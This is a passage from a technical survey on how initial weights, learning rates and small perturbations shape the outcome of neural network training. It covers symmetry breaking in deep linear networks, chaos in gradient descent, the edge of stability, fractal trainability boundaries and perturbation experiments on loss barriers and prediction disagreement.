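In deeper models, the final split also depends on the overall size of the starting weights. With two weights per feature, a 1% head start gives a final split of 0.5025 to 0.4975 at any scale. With three, the same head start gives 0.509 to 0.491 if the effective weights start near 0.01, and about 0.68 to 0.32 if they start near 0.000001.

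The training procedure treats the features alike. If they had started exactly equal, they would have stayed equal and ended at 0.5 each. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove that in many kinds of network, gradient flow likewise keeps two units in a layer identical if their weights are identical. An unequal result therefore has to come from unequal starting values, however slight the difference. Physicists call this symmetry breaking, because the outcome lacks a symmetry that the problem has.

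In *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022) studied the same competition between whole pathways of layers. They trained networks with two pathways, each with 1,000 units per hidden layer, on a small dataset that linked eight objects to their properties. With two layers of weights, the pathways shared the learned associations roughly evenly. With seven, most of the strongest associations ended up almost entirely in one pathway, and changing the random seed changed which pathway held which associations. The trend was the same when they added common nonlinear functions to the units.

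### Deep linear networks

The networks in most of these experiments are deep linear networks, in which every layer computes weighted sums and nothing else. Such a network can only represent linear functions of its inputs, but its training is nonlinear because the layers' weights multiply one another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found formulas for the entire course of training, assuming uncorrelated inputs and specially aligned starting weights. Under these conditions, training a network with one hidden layer splits into independent copies of the two-weight problem. Each copy fits a product $ab$ to a target $s$, the strength of one pattern of association between inputs and outputs. From a balanced start with product $u_0$, the product at time $t$ is

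$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st} - 1 + s/u_0}$$

The curve stays near zero for a while, then rises steeply and levels off at $s$. With $u_0 = 0.0001$, an association of strength 2 is half learned at time 2.5 and one of strength 1 at time 4.6. The weaker association would need a starting product about 70 times larger to be half learned as early, so the order of learning depends largely on the data rather than on the seed. Saxe and colleagues found that the formula also approximated learning reasonably well in linear networks with small random starting weights and in one nonlinear network on the same task, though they expected the nonlinear result to depend on the problem.

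Later work describes such training as moving from one saddle to the next. The loss stays nearly level while the weights are close to one saddle, falls quickly as the network learns another association, and levels off again near the next saddle. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, show that when the starting weights are very small and one association is the strongest, the route from the first saddle to the next is unique up to rotations of the hidden layers. A rotation changes the weights but not the function, as the change of sign did in the two-weight model. They prove that this happens with certainty for networks of up to three layers and with a probability of at least one half for deeper ones. They conjecture that the network then continues from saddle to saddle. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) studies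 the full sequence of jumps for the type of model used in the house-price example.

Zhang and colleagues study other architectures and find that the cause of unequal growth varies. In two-layer models that are linear in their first-layer weights, the data determine which direction grows first. In models that are quadratic in those weights, including a simplified version of the attention mechanism that language models use, differences between the units' starting weights determine which unit grows first.

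The starting weights also affect how long training takes. Saxe, in *Précis of Deep linear neural networks*, calls learning in deep linear networks "exquisitely sensitive" to the starting weights, referring mainly to its speed. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove a law for how long a network with smooth nonlinear units takes to leave the first saddle. If $r$ of its layers start with weights of size $\varepsilon$ and the rest at ordinary size, the time is proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r = 2$ and to $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for $r \geq 3$. Making the small weights ten times smaller therefore adds a fixed delay when $r = 2$, but makes the wait about ten times as long when $r = 3$. If the number of training steps is fixed in advance, this can determine whether the model learns anything.

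### Knowing the start and knowing the recipe

Anyone who knows the starting weights of the house-price model can predict the result without training it. This is true even if the starts are not balanced. During gradient flow, the sum $a_i + b_i$ grows by the same factor for both features, while the difference $a_i - b_i$ shrinks. If all four weights start small, the final weight of the first feature is therefore very close to

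$$u_1 = \frac{(a_1+b_1)^2}{(a_1+b_1)^2 + (a_2+b_2)^2}$$

Now suppose someone knows only that all four weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and a small standard deviation. The formula then gives only probabilities. In about 41% of runs, one of the features ends up with more than 90% of the total weight. In only about 13% of runs do both features have between 40% and 60%. The predicted price of a house with three bedrooms and one bathroom can be anything from \$100,000 to \$300,000. The average is \$200,000, but few runs come close to it. Knowing the standard deviation more exactly does not help, because it cancels out of the formula. They can still be sure that every run will correctly price a house with equal numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms.

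The outcome is easier to predict from the recipe when many units serve each feature, because their random initial values average out. The standard deviation of the first feature's share is 35 percentage points with one pair of weights per feature and 5 percentage points with 100 pairs. Shi and colleagues likewise find that the pathways share every association equally in the limit of infinitely wide layers. At any finite width, some inequality remains, and depth can amplify it.

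### What these models leave out

The house-price model's behavior depends heavily on keeping its two features in separate pathways. If the features share the outer weight, so that the model is $b(a_1x_1 + a_2x_2)$, training adds the same amount to $a_1$ and $a_2$. With starting values of $a_1 = 0.1$, $a_2 = 0.032$ and $b = 0.1$, the effective weights end at about 0.53 and 0.47, even though $a_1$ started about three times as large as $a_2$.

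Real features are also rarely exact duplicates. If a few houses in the training data had unequal numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, one split would fit best and training would slowly approach it, so the starting point would matter less the longer training continued. Not every network starts near a saddle, either. Jacot and colleagues prove that very wide linear networks with large enough random initial weights start close to a perfect solution and far from any saddle.

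A more basic limitation is that most of these models compute linear functions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) defends deep linear networks as a source of intuition because they reproduce many phenomena of real training, including plateaus and a strong dependence on the starting weights. The paper adds that the solvable models that are nonlinear in both data and weights each capture only part of what real networks do, and that no general framework yet unites them.

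Finally, gradient flow ignores the size of the steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, show that large steps can undo the symmetry breaking. With three weights per feature, the largest curvature is 3 at a solution that uses only one feature and about 2.4 at an even split. By the $2/\lambda$ rule for linear models, the one-feature solution becomes unstable at learning rates above 0.67, while the even split remains stable up to 0.84. Between these values, one feature first dominates as before. The prediction error then starts to oscillate, and the oscillations shift weight to the other feature until the curvature is low enough for stability. Kim and Lee observed the same rebalancing in linear networks with 20 layers and in a small nonlinear network. The random choice of batches may have a similar effect. *Do Deep Networks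 Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that noisy steps of finite size can erase traces of the starting weights that gradient flow would preserve. But large steps do not always make runs more alike, and at some learning rates they make gradient descent chaotic.

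## Chaos in gradient descent at large learning rates

Chaos is bounded, deterministic motion in which tiny differences grow exponentially on average. In a chaotic training run, the weights stay within a limited region but never settle, and the updates keep magnifying small differences for as long as the run continues. A diverging linear model doesn't meet this definition because its weights grow without bound, and leaving a saddle point doesn't meet it because the magnification is temporary.

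### The Lyapunov exponent

Take a model with a single weight $w$. If two runs differ by a tiny amount, the next step multiplies the difference by $1 - \eta L''(w)$, where $L''(w)$ is the curvature at the current weight. In a linear model this factor is the same at every step. In a nonlinear model it changes as the weight moves, so a difference may shrink at one step and grow at the next. The Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average of the logarithm of the factor's size:

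$$\Lambda = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ln\left|1 - \eta L''(w_t)\right|$$

After $T$ steps, a tiny difference between two runs is multiplied by about $e^{\Lambda T}$. Nearby runs get closer together if the exponent $\Lambda$ is negative, and a run that stays bounded is chaotic if $\Lambda$ is positive. If $\Lambda = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, for example, differences double at each step on average. A model with many weights has one exponent for each independent direction, and the largest usually determines how fast two runs separate.

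### A one-weight model that becomes chaotic

Chaos needs no large network. Consider the loss

$$L(x) = \frac{x^3}{3} - \frac{x^2}{2}$$

Its slope is $x^2 - x$, so it has a minimum at $x = 1$, where the curvature is 1, and a maximum at $x = 0$. One step of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta(x_t^2 - x_t) = (1+\eta)x_t - \eta x_t^2$$

Now measure the weight on a different scale by setting $y = \eta x/(1+\eta)$. The same step becomes

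$$y_{t+1} = r\,y_t(1-y_t), \qquad r = 1+\eta$$

This is the logistic map, the standard textbook example of chaos. What a run does in the long term depends on the learning rate, provided that it starts with $y$ between 0 and 1:

| Learning rate | Behaviour of almost every run |
|---|---|
| below 2 | settles at the minimum |
| 2 to about 2.45 | ends up alternating between two values |
| about 2.45 to 2.57 | cycles through 4 values, then 8, then 16 and so on as the learning rate rises |
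| about 2.57 to 3 | chaotic at most learning rates, with gaps in which regular cycles return |
| above 3 | leaves the region and diverges |

The behavior changes at a learning rate of 2 because the curvature at the minimum is 1, which puts the $2/\lambda$ threshold from linear models at 2. A linear model would diverge above this threshold. Here the curvature, $2x - 1$, falls as $x$ decreases, so the oscillations stop growing once they reach regions of lower curvature.

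At a learning rate of 3 the update is $x_{t+1} = 4x_t - 3x_t^2$. Two runs that start 0.001 apart have little in common after ten steps:

| Step | Run from 0.500 | Run from 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.501 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 1.080 | 1.093 |
| 6 | 1.263 | 1.290 |
| 8 | 0.853 | 0.591 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.067 |

We can compute the exponent exactly in this case. If $x_0 = \tfrac{4}{3}\sin^2\theta$, then the double-angle identity for sine gives $x_t = \tfrac{4}{3}\sin^2(2^t\theta)$. Each step doubles the angle and therefore any error in it, so $\Lambda = \ln 2$.

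### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster knows the starting weight to within $\delta$ and can tolerate an error of $\Delta$. The forecast is useful for about

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\Lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

steps. At a learning rate of 3, an initial error of $10^{-12}$ reaches order one after about 40 steps. Reducing the initial error to $10^{-24}$ would take twice as many correct digits and extend the horizon only to about 80 steps. A thousandfold gain in precision buys just ten more steps.

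The formula $y = 2^{40}x$ magnifies errors as much as 40 of these steps do, but its result is easy to predict because it grows by the same factor as the error. A forecast that starts with twelve correct digits still has twelve at the end. In the chaotic model, the weight always stays between 0 and 4/3, so once the error has grown to that size, the forecast is no better than a guess.

Rounding alone limits how far ahead training can be predicted. Standard arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so two chips that round differently would produce completely different results after roughly 50 steps.

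Averages remain predictable. At a learning rate of 3, almost every run spends one third of its steps above $x = 1$, and its average loss approaches $-7/81$, or about −0.086, compared with a minimum loss of about −0.167. One can therefore forecast the average loss over a million steps very accurately without knowing where the weight will be at step 1,000.

### Chaos in models with more weights

The cubic loss is artificial because it falls without limit when $x$ is negative. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025) instead uses the loss $w^4/4 - w^2/2$, which has minima at −1 and 1 and rises on both sides. Gradient descent on this loss goes through the same kind of period doubling into chaos as the learning rate increases. The two-weight model $y = abx$ from the previous section follows exactly this update rule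 if its weights start equal. The minima lose stability at a learning rate of 1, and at a learning rate of 2, tiny differences triple on average at every step.

Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *From Stability to Chaos*, proved a similar result for quadratic regression, in which the prediction depends on the square of a weighted sum of the inputs. If the training inputs are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), the error follows

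$$z_{t+1} = z_t\left(z_t^2 + (a-2)z_t + 1 - 2a\right)$$

where $a$ increases with the learning rate. For almost every start in the relevant range, the error shrinks steadily when $a$ is at most about 0.83. Between 0.83 and 1 it still goes to zero, but with temporary jumps. Above 1 it oscillates periodically, from some value $a_*$ between 1 and 2 the map is chaotic, and above 2 the error diverges. In simulations, the same five phases appeared with inputs that were not orthogonal. Averaging the predictions over the course of training also steadied the test error in the oscillating phases, much as the average loss of the one-weight model was predictable.

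Chen and colleagues use Li and Yorke's definition of chaos, which requires cycles of every length and a large set of starting points whose paths repeatedly approach one another and separate. The logistic map at $\eta = 2.83$ meets this definition, yet almost every run settles into a cycle of three values. So proving that a training rule is chaotic in this sense doesn't prove that a typical run is hard to predict.

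Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, obtained sharper results for matrix factorization, the task of writing a given matrix as a product of two others. In the simplest case the matrix is a single number $y$, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(u \cdot v - y)^2$ for two lists of weights $u$ and $v$. They found the exact learning rate at which training stops working. Writing $s = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2$ for the sum of the squared starting weights, it is

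$$\eta^* = \min\left\{\frac{1}{|y|},\ \frac{8}{s + \sqrt{s^2 - 16y(u\cdot v - y)}}\right\}$$

For almost every start, training converges to a perfect solution below $\eta^*$ and to none above it.

In the two-weight model with a target of 1 and a start at (2, 2), the formula gives $\eta^* = 2/3$. At that learning rate, gradient descent alternates forever between (2, 2) and (−2, −2). At learning rates below 1/3, it ends at (1, 1). It ends at (−1, −1) at 0.60, (1, 1) at 0.65, and (−1, −1) at 0.66. As the learning rate approaches 2/3, the endpoint switches between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) more and more often.

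Liang and Montúfar prove a strong form of this sensitivity for the starting weights. Any neighbourhood of a point on the edge of the convergence region, however small, contains starting weights that lead to solutions with arbitrarily large weights and others that lead to the saddle at zero. Even excluding outcomes that have probability zero under random sampling, the curvature at the final solution can take any value from the lowest possible up to $2/\eta$. At small learning rates, gradient descent has simple tendencies, such as ending near its starting point, but these disappear close to the critical learning rate.

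However, all the perfect solutions in this problem have the same product $u \cdot v$, so they compute the same function. The theorem shows that the final weights are unpredictable, but a user of the model would see no difference in its outputs as long as training converged.

In linear models, a ridge penalty made the outcome independent of the starting weights. In Liang and Montúfar's problem, it makes training converge only from a region of starting weights whose boundary is fractal, with detail at every scale. After they remove the problem's symmetries, the boundary consists of three smaller copies of itself. Convergence is hard to predict near this boundary, because a tiny change in the starting weights can decide whether training converges. The penalty also leaves only two candidate solutions for a typical start, the nearest and the farthest, and near some boundary points an arbitrarily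 small change switches between them. Liang and Montúfar also give a learning rate, calculated from the starting weights, below which almost every run converges. Below half that rate, training always reaches the nearest solution.

The proofs extend to full matrices only for special starting weights, including the identity matrix. The sensitivity near the boundary persisted in experiments with random starting weights and with products of three matrices.

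### Fractal boundaries between success and failure

Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, produced images of such boundaries for small neural networks. His network had 16 inputs, one layer of 16 hidden units, 272 weights and 272 random training examples. He gave the two layers separate learning rates and trained the network at every point on a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of learning-rate pairs. Each run used the same starting weights and data and lasted 500 steps (sometimes 1,000). He coloured each point by whether training converged or diverged, then zoomed in on the boundary and repeated the experiment, doubling the magnification about 50 times.

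New detail kept appearing across more than ten orders of magnitude in scale, down to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. The result held in all six conditions he tried, including a deep linear network, training on a single example, and training on batches of 16. The fine structure's persistence with batches surprised him because he had expected their randomness to blur it.

The fractal dimension measures how rough such a boundary is. It is 1 for a smooth curve and approaches 2 for a curve so rough that it nearly fills the plane. Sohl-Dickstein's estimates ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, according to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025). That paper also reports fractal-like boundaries for transformers, the type of network behind language models.

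These numbers translate into predictability. Suppose someone knows both learning rates to within $\varepsilon$. The outcome is uncertain for settings within about $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. Covering a boundary of dimension $D$ takes roughly $\varepsilon^{-D}$ squares of side $\varepsilon$, each with an area of $\varepsilon^2$, so the uncertain area is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2-D}$. Knowing the learning rates ten times more precisely has the following effect:

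| Dimension of the boundary | Uncertain area shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 1 (smooth) | 10 |
| 1.17 | 6.8 |
| 1.98 | 1.05 |

In the roughest case, extra precision is almost worthless near the boundary, just as it was in the chaotic one-weight model.

The images in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* cover only the boundary between successful and failed training. Far from that boundary, small changes to the learning rates did not turn success into failure. Sohl-Dickstein counted a run as successful if the average of its last 20 losses was below its starting loss. The boundary therefore separates runs that blow up from runs that make any progress, which is a much cruder distinction than the one between good and bad models. Sohl-Dickstein chose the regions shown in the images by hand, and he notes that parts of the boundary cannot be fractal. For example, if the first layer's learning rate is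 close to zero, only the output layer trains, and the problem reduces to linear regression.

The boundary still matters to engineers because, as he points out, the best-performing settings tend to lie close to it. An automatic search for good settings therefore tends to move towards the region where small changes have the most erratic effects.

### Measured exponents in small networks

In a real network the Lyapunov exponent has to come from experiments. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, start with one set of weights and make several copies, changing each weight by a random amount of at most $10^{-8}$. They train the original and the copies with full-batch gradient descent, so that chance plays no part, and add up the absolute differences between the weights after each step. The growth eventually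 levels off because the runs are as far apart as they can get. If that happens after $\tau$ steps, the estimated exponent is

$$\Lambda \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\ln\frac{\bar d(\tau)}{\bar d(0)}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average distance between the original and its copies. Averaging this over many different starts gives the exponent for a learning rate.

The main network had 83 weights and was trained to distinguish three species of iris from four measurements of each flower. At a learning rate of 0.01, the copies slowly drifted away from the original, but not exponentially. The drift looked similar whether the perturbation was $10^{-14}$ or $10^{-2}$. At a learning rate of 1, many runs separated exponentially within the first 200 steps, with an average exponent of about 0.33, so the distance doubled roughly every two steps. The loss jumped up and down but ended near zero. At a learning rate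 of 5, the network mostly failed to learn, and its loss alternated between nearly regular cycles and irregular bursts.

Danovski and colleagues used 500 starts but discarded about 10% of them because the growth was too slow or did not fit an exponential curve. The exponent of 0.33 therefore describes only the starts with clear exponential growth, and an average over all 500 would be somewhat lower.

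Jiménez-González and colleagues used the same method on a network with about 50,000 weights, trained on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They tested 50 starts at each learning rate. At low learning rates, none showed exponential separation. The share with a positive exponent rose steeply between learning rates of 1 and 10 and came close to 100% at about 7.5. At a learning rate of 10, the average exponent was about 0.68, nearly the same as for the logistic map at its most chaotic, and the distance stopped growing after about 30 steps.

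The network also reached 90% test accuracy in the fewest steps at a learning rate of about 7.5. Jiménez-González and colleagues interpret this as a balance between exploring many sets of weights and improving the current one. They found the same pattern on other datasets, including small colour photographs, and in deeper and convolutional networks. A higher learning rate also makes each step longer, which could explain much of the gain, so the coincidence does not prove that chaos speeds up learning.

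A follow-up paper, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026), reduced the state of the MNIST network at each step to a single number, chosen to preserve the distances between states at different steps. The exponents calculated from this number closely matched those from all 50,000 weights. The number also gave a time, equivalent to the prediction horizon, after which two nearby runs no longer resembled each other.

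In the successful runs, the exponential growth lasted only a few dozen steps, after which the network settled down and learned its task. Researchers call this transient chaos, unlike the chaos of the logistic map, where differences grow for as long as the run lasts. A few dozen steps are still enough to turn a difference of $10^{-8}$ into a large one. The measurements are of distances between weights, so they don't show how many answers changed.

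Nearby training runs can also separate exponentially while the loss falls steadily, as Danovski and colleagues found at a learning rate of 1 in preliminary MNIST experiments with 5,000 images and a different type of unit.

### The edge of stability

The one-weight model becomes chaotic because its only minimum has a curvature of 1. If the learning rate is above 2, the run has no flatter minimum to move to. Large networks usually have many solutions with different curvatures, and gradient descent can move towards the flatter ones.

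In 2021, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and found that the largest curvature tended to rise for as long as it was below $2/\eta$. Once it crossed $2/\eta$, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction, and for a while the oscillations grew exactly as they would in a linear model. The run then continued without diverging, and the largest curvature hovered at or just above $2/\eta$. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability and found it in many types of network, including a small transformer trained on text.

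Training can stay below the threshold, but this takes far more steps. In one image classifier, the largest curvature would rise from 6.3 to about 2,228 if the steps were infinitely small. Staying below the threshold throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas the same network finished training in 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16. Reducing the learning rate partway through helps only briefly, because the curvature then starts rising again until it reaches the new, higher threshold.

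An oscillating run lowers its own curvature. Suppose the weights bounce back and forth around a point $\bar w$ along the steepest direction $v$, and that their current displacement is $q$. If $S$ is the largest curvature, the gradient at the displaced point is approximately

$$\nabla L(\bar w + qv) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + qS(\bar w)v + \tfrac{1}{2}q^2\,\nabla S(\bar w)$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient, and the second produces the bouncing. The third points in the direction of increasing curvature. Since gradient descent moves against the gradient, every step also reduces the curvature a little. This reduction grows with the square of the displacement, so it is negligible for small oscillations and strong for large ones. Once the curvature drops below $2/\eta$, the oscillations die down, the curvature starts to rise again, and the cycle repeats. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability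 Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function that behaves this way and proves why its runs end with a curvature just below the threshold.

The details of the oscillations can be chaotic. In later work on central flows, Cohen and colleagues note that the oscillations are highly sensitive to the starting point even when only one direction is unstable. Usually several directions are unstable at once, and their interactions often produce chaos.

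But the average path is much easier to predict than the individual steps. Over many steps the bouncing term cancels out, because the displacement is positive about as often as it is negative. The curvature term does not cancel, because $q^2$ is never negative. With one unstable direction, this leaves the equation

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

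where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the oscillations. Cohen and colleagues determine $\sigma^2$ by requiring that the curvature stay at $2/\eta$, a condition that only one value satisfies. The solution of this equation is called the central flow, and they also derive a version for any number of unstable directions.

In a transformer trained to classify images, the actual weights stayed close to the central flow, whereas gradient flow, which ignores the oscillations, moved further and further away from them. The central flow equation also correctly predicted the average size of the oscillations. In other networks, central flows closely matched the smoothed loss curves, including those of RMSProp, a method that adapts the learning rate of each weight during training.

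If two runs both stay close to the same central flow, they also stay close to each other, however chaotic their oscillations are. Using the central flow to predict a run still takes substantial computation, because its equation must be solved for the particular network and data. The derivation is informal, and the experiments cover only training without random batches.

### Learning rates used in practice

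The stability of gradient descent depends on the product of the learning rate and the curvature. Curvature varies greatly between networks, so a learning rate of 7.5 in one network can't be compared directly with 0.01 in another. Danovski and colleagues chose high values partly because small networks on easy tasks need them to reach the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues found that ordinary image classifiers reach it at every reasonable learning rate, so the instability that leads to chaos in the toy models is also present in practical training.

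The edge of stability usually has milder consequences than full chaos. Liang and Montúfar trained a small network on 50 photographs at many learning rates $\eta$, always from the same starting weights. Over a range of lower learning rates, the size of the final weights and the final curvature changed smoothly, and the curvature ended close to $2/\eta$. At higher learning rates, both became erratic, and the final curvature took almost any value below $2/\eta$. The edge of stability and full chaos were therefore separate regimes in this network, and slight changes in the learning rate made these two quantities unpredictable only in the chaotic regime.

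This fits with the positive exponents that the other two groups measured in successful runs. An exponent measures how fast tiny differences grow or shrink over a few dozen steps. Two runs can separate exponentially during that time, oscillate out of step, and still end up with similar curvature and accuracy.

Practical training also uses random batches, which make the $2/\eta$ rule inexact. Cohen and colleagues found that the curvature then need not settle at any particular value, although larger learning rates and smaller batches both keep it lower. The Lyapunov exponent still applies. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies points where the gradient is zero for every batch. Near such a point, when there is only one direction, the exponent is the average of $\ln|1 - \eta h|$, where $h$ is the curvature of the loss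 on a random batch. If the exponent is negative, the point attracts nearby runs.

For example, suppose half of the batches have a curvature of 1 and the other half −1.2. The average curvature is −0.1, so full-batch gradient descent would move away from the point. Training on random batches also moves away at a learning rate of 0.1, because the two factors, 0.9 and 1.12, multiply to slightly more than 1. At a learning rate of 0.5, the factors are 0.5 and 1.6, which multiply to 0.8, so two runs that start near the point converge to it and to each other, even though every step is random. At a learning rate of 3, the factors are −2 and 4.6, and the runs move apart. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) uses Lyapunov exponents in a similar way to determine which solutions are stable when a network can fit all its training data.

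Jiménez-González and colleagues leave the effects of random batches and of learning rates that change during training to future work. Their largest exponents come from networks with about 50,000 weights, trained on the full dataset at every step with a constant learning rate. These results do not show how fast nearby runs separate in much larger networks trained with random batches.

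## Experiments that perturb a network during training

To find out how sensitive practical training is, with its random batches and changing learning rates, researchers use the following experiment:

1. Train a network up to some step $t$.
2. Copy it.
3. Change one copy slightly, for example by adding a tiny number to one weight.
4. Train both copies to the end with the same batches in the same order and the same random choices.
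5. Compare the two finished networks.

Both copies see the same batches, so only the change in step 3 can cause a difference between them. As a check, Kwok and colleagues trained pairs without perturbation, and the two networks in each pair were identical. Varying $t$ shows when a network is sensitive, and varying the size of the perturbation shows how much the size matters.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues copied partly trained networks and trained the copies with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. Their experiment measured the effect of ordinary training noise, which disturbs a network at every step, so it couldn't isolate the effect of one small disturbance. Summers and Dinneen isolated that effect in 2021 by holding all the noise fixed and changing one starting weight. In 2025,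 Kwok and colleagues applied single perturbations of many sizes at many points in training.

### Loss barriers

Frankle and colleagues compared two finished networks by walking in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and testing the networks along the way. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss on this line, above the interpolated values of the two ends:

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big)-\alpha L(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\Big]$$

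If the barrier is zero, researchers say the two networks lie in the same valley (or basin) of the loss surface. The barrier is always zero when the loss is convex.

Two models can compute the same function despite a barrier between them, or behave differently without one, so finding out whether their answers differ takes a separate measurement, such as the disagreement rate. For example, the two-weight model $y = abx$ has perfect solutions at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) that compute the same function, but the loss halfway between them, at (0, 0), is 0.5, so the barrier is 0.5. The linear models with weights (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.9) have no barrier between them on their training data, but they predict 0 and 1 for the input (5, −5).

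Frankle and colleagues used the share of wrong answers instead of the loss, and treated a barrier below two percentage points as zero. They tested networks on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and on ImageNet (over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The table gives the point in training after which copies ended in the same valley despite different noise:

| Network | Images | Share of training completed |
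|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When Frankle and colleagues copied the networks at the very start of training, every network except LeNet did no better than random guessing at some point on the straight line between the copies' weights. Copies made later have less time to separate, which might have explained why the barriers between them were smaller. To rule this out for the two CIFAR-10 networks, the researchers gave late copies a full-length training run, and the barriers did not change.

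These figures use test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 was not stable at any of the points tested.

### Changing a single weight

When Summers and Dinneen changed one starting weight by the smallest possible amount, the two runs separated within three passes through the data:

| Epoch | Accuracy of the two runs | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
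| 1 | 25.74% and 25.56% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 33.45% and 31.12% | 2.33 |
| 3 | 41.27% and 30.85% | 10.42 |
| 500 (end) | 90.12% and 90.0% | 0.12 |

The gap in accuracy closed again, but the differences in single answers remained. Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment 100 times, each time changing a different random weight, and pairs of finished networks disagreed on 10.6% of test images. They then compared this with the usual sources of variation, using 100 runs for each:

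| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| All starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random alterations of the images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding on the graphics chip | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One starting weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 | 10.6% |

If the four sources contributed independently, their variances would add, and all four together would give a standard deviation of about 0.47 points, but the measured value is 0.26. The simplest explanation is that training amplifies any disturbance until the differences reach a ceiling, and that each source alone is enough to reach it.

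The same happened in a small language model, where pairs of runs disagreed on 17.3% of predictions with different starting weights and on 17.7% after the change to one weight. The effect was weaker on MNIST, where the tiny change caused 0.30% disagreement, compared with 0.56% for all sources together. In linear models, the change altered no test predictions, as the theory of convex losses suggests, but adding a single hidden layer made the instability return.

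Jordan confirmed the result with a different network and a somewhat larger change, multiplying one random starting weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the changed and unchanged networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch of data, or only the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect.

Jordan also found that the result depends on the length of training. In short runs, changing one weight led to 7.0% to 7.5% disagreement, whereas different seeds led to about 8.5%. With four epochs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.38 points when only the starting weights varied and 0.45 points when everything varied. With 64 epochs, the standard deviations were 0.158 and 0.160, a difference that was not statistically significant even with 4,000 runs.

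Earlier studies disagree about which source of variation matters most. Fort and colleagues (2019) found that data order matters less than the starting weights, at least at low learning rates. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* also attributes more of the disagreement between networks to the starting weights, while Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found that data order matters more. The studies may differ because a larger disturbance can still have a larger effect until the differences between networks reach their ceiling. The ranking of the sources could therefore depend on how long each group trained and at what learning rate.

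There is less evidence for a larger language model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports a standard deviation in final loss of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, varying both would have given about 0.0105. These results are consistent with those for image classifiers, but each standard deviation comes from only five runs, too few to distinguish 0.0082 from 0.0105.

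### The size and timing of a perturbation

Kwok and colleagues worked mainly with a 20-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. They used two kinds of perturbation, both measured relative to the size of the starting weights. One imitated an extra training step on a random batch, rescaled to the desired size. The other was random noise in all directions.

Kwok and colleagues found that even a 0.01% perturbation at the start of training led to a large loss barrier. They then applied changes of this size to smaller and smaller fractions of the weights, and changing a single weight was still enough. That disturbance is well below the hardware's rounding noise. They called this sensitivity the butterfly effect.

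The same perturbations led to much lower barriers when applied after only 0.5% of training, or about 125 steps. At that point the learning rate was still in warm-up, rising from zero to its full value over the first 2% of training. Stability kept increasing afterwards, and in the second half of training only perturbations of about 10% still caused a barrier.

At the start of training, random noise and an extra training step both led to high barriers, so the direction of the perturbation mattered little. Later, the networks tolerated random noise better than an extra step of the same size. Results for one kind of perturbation later in training therefore may not carry over to another.

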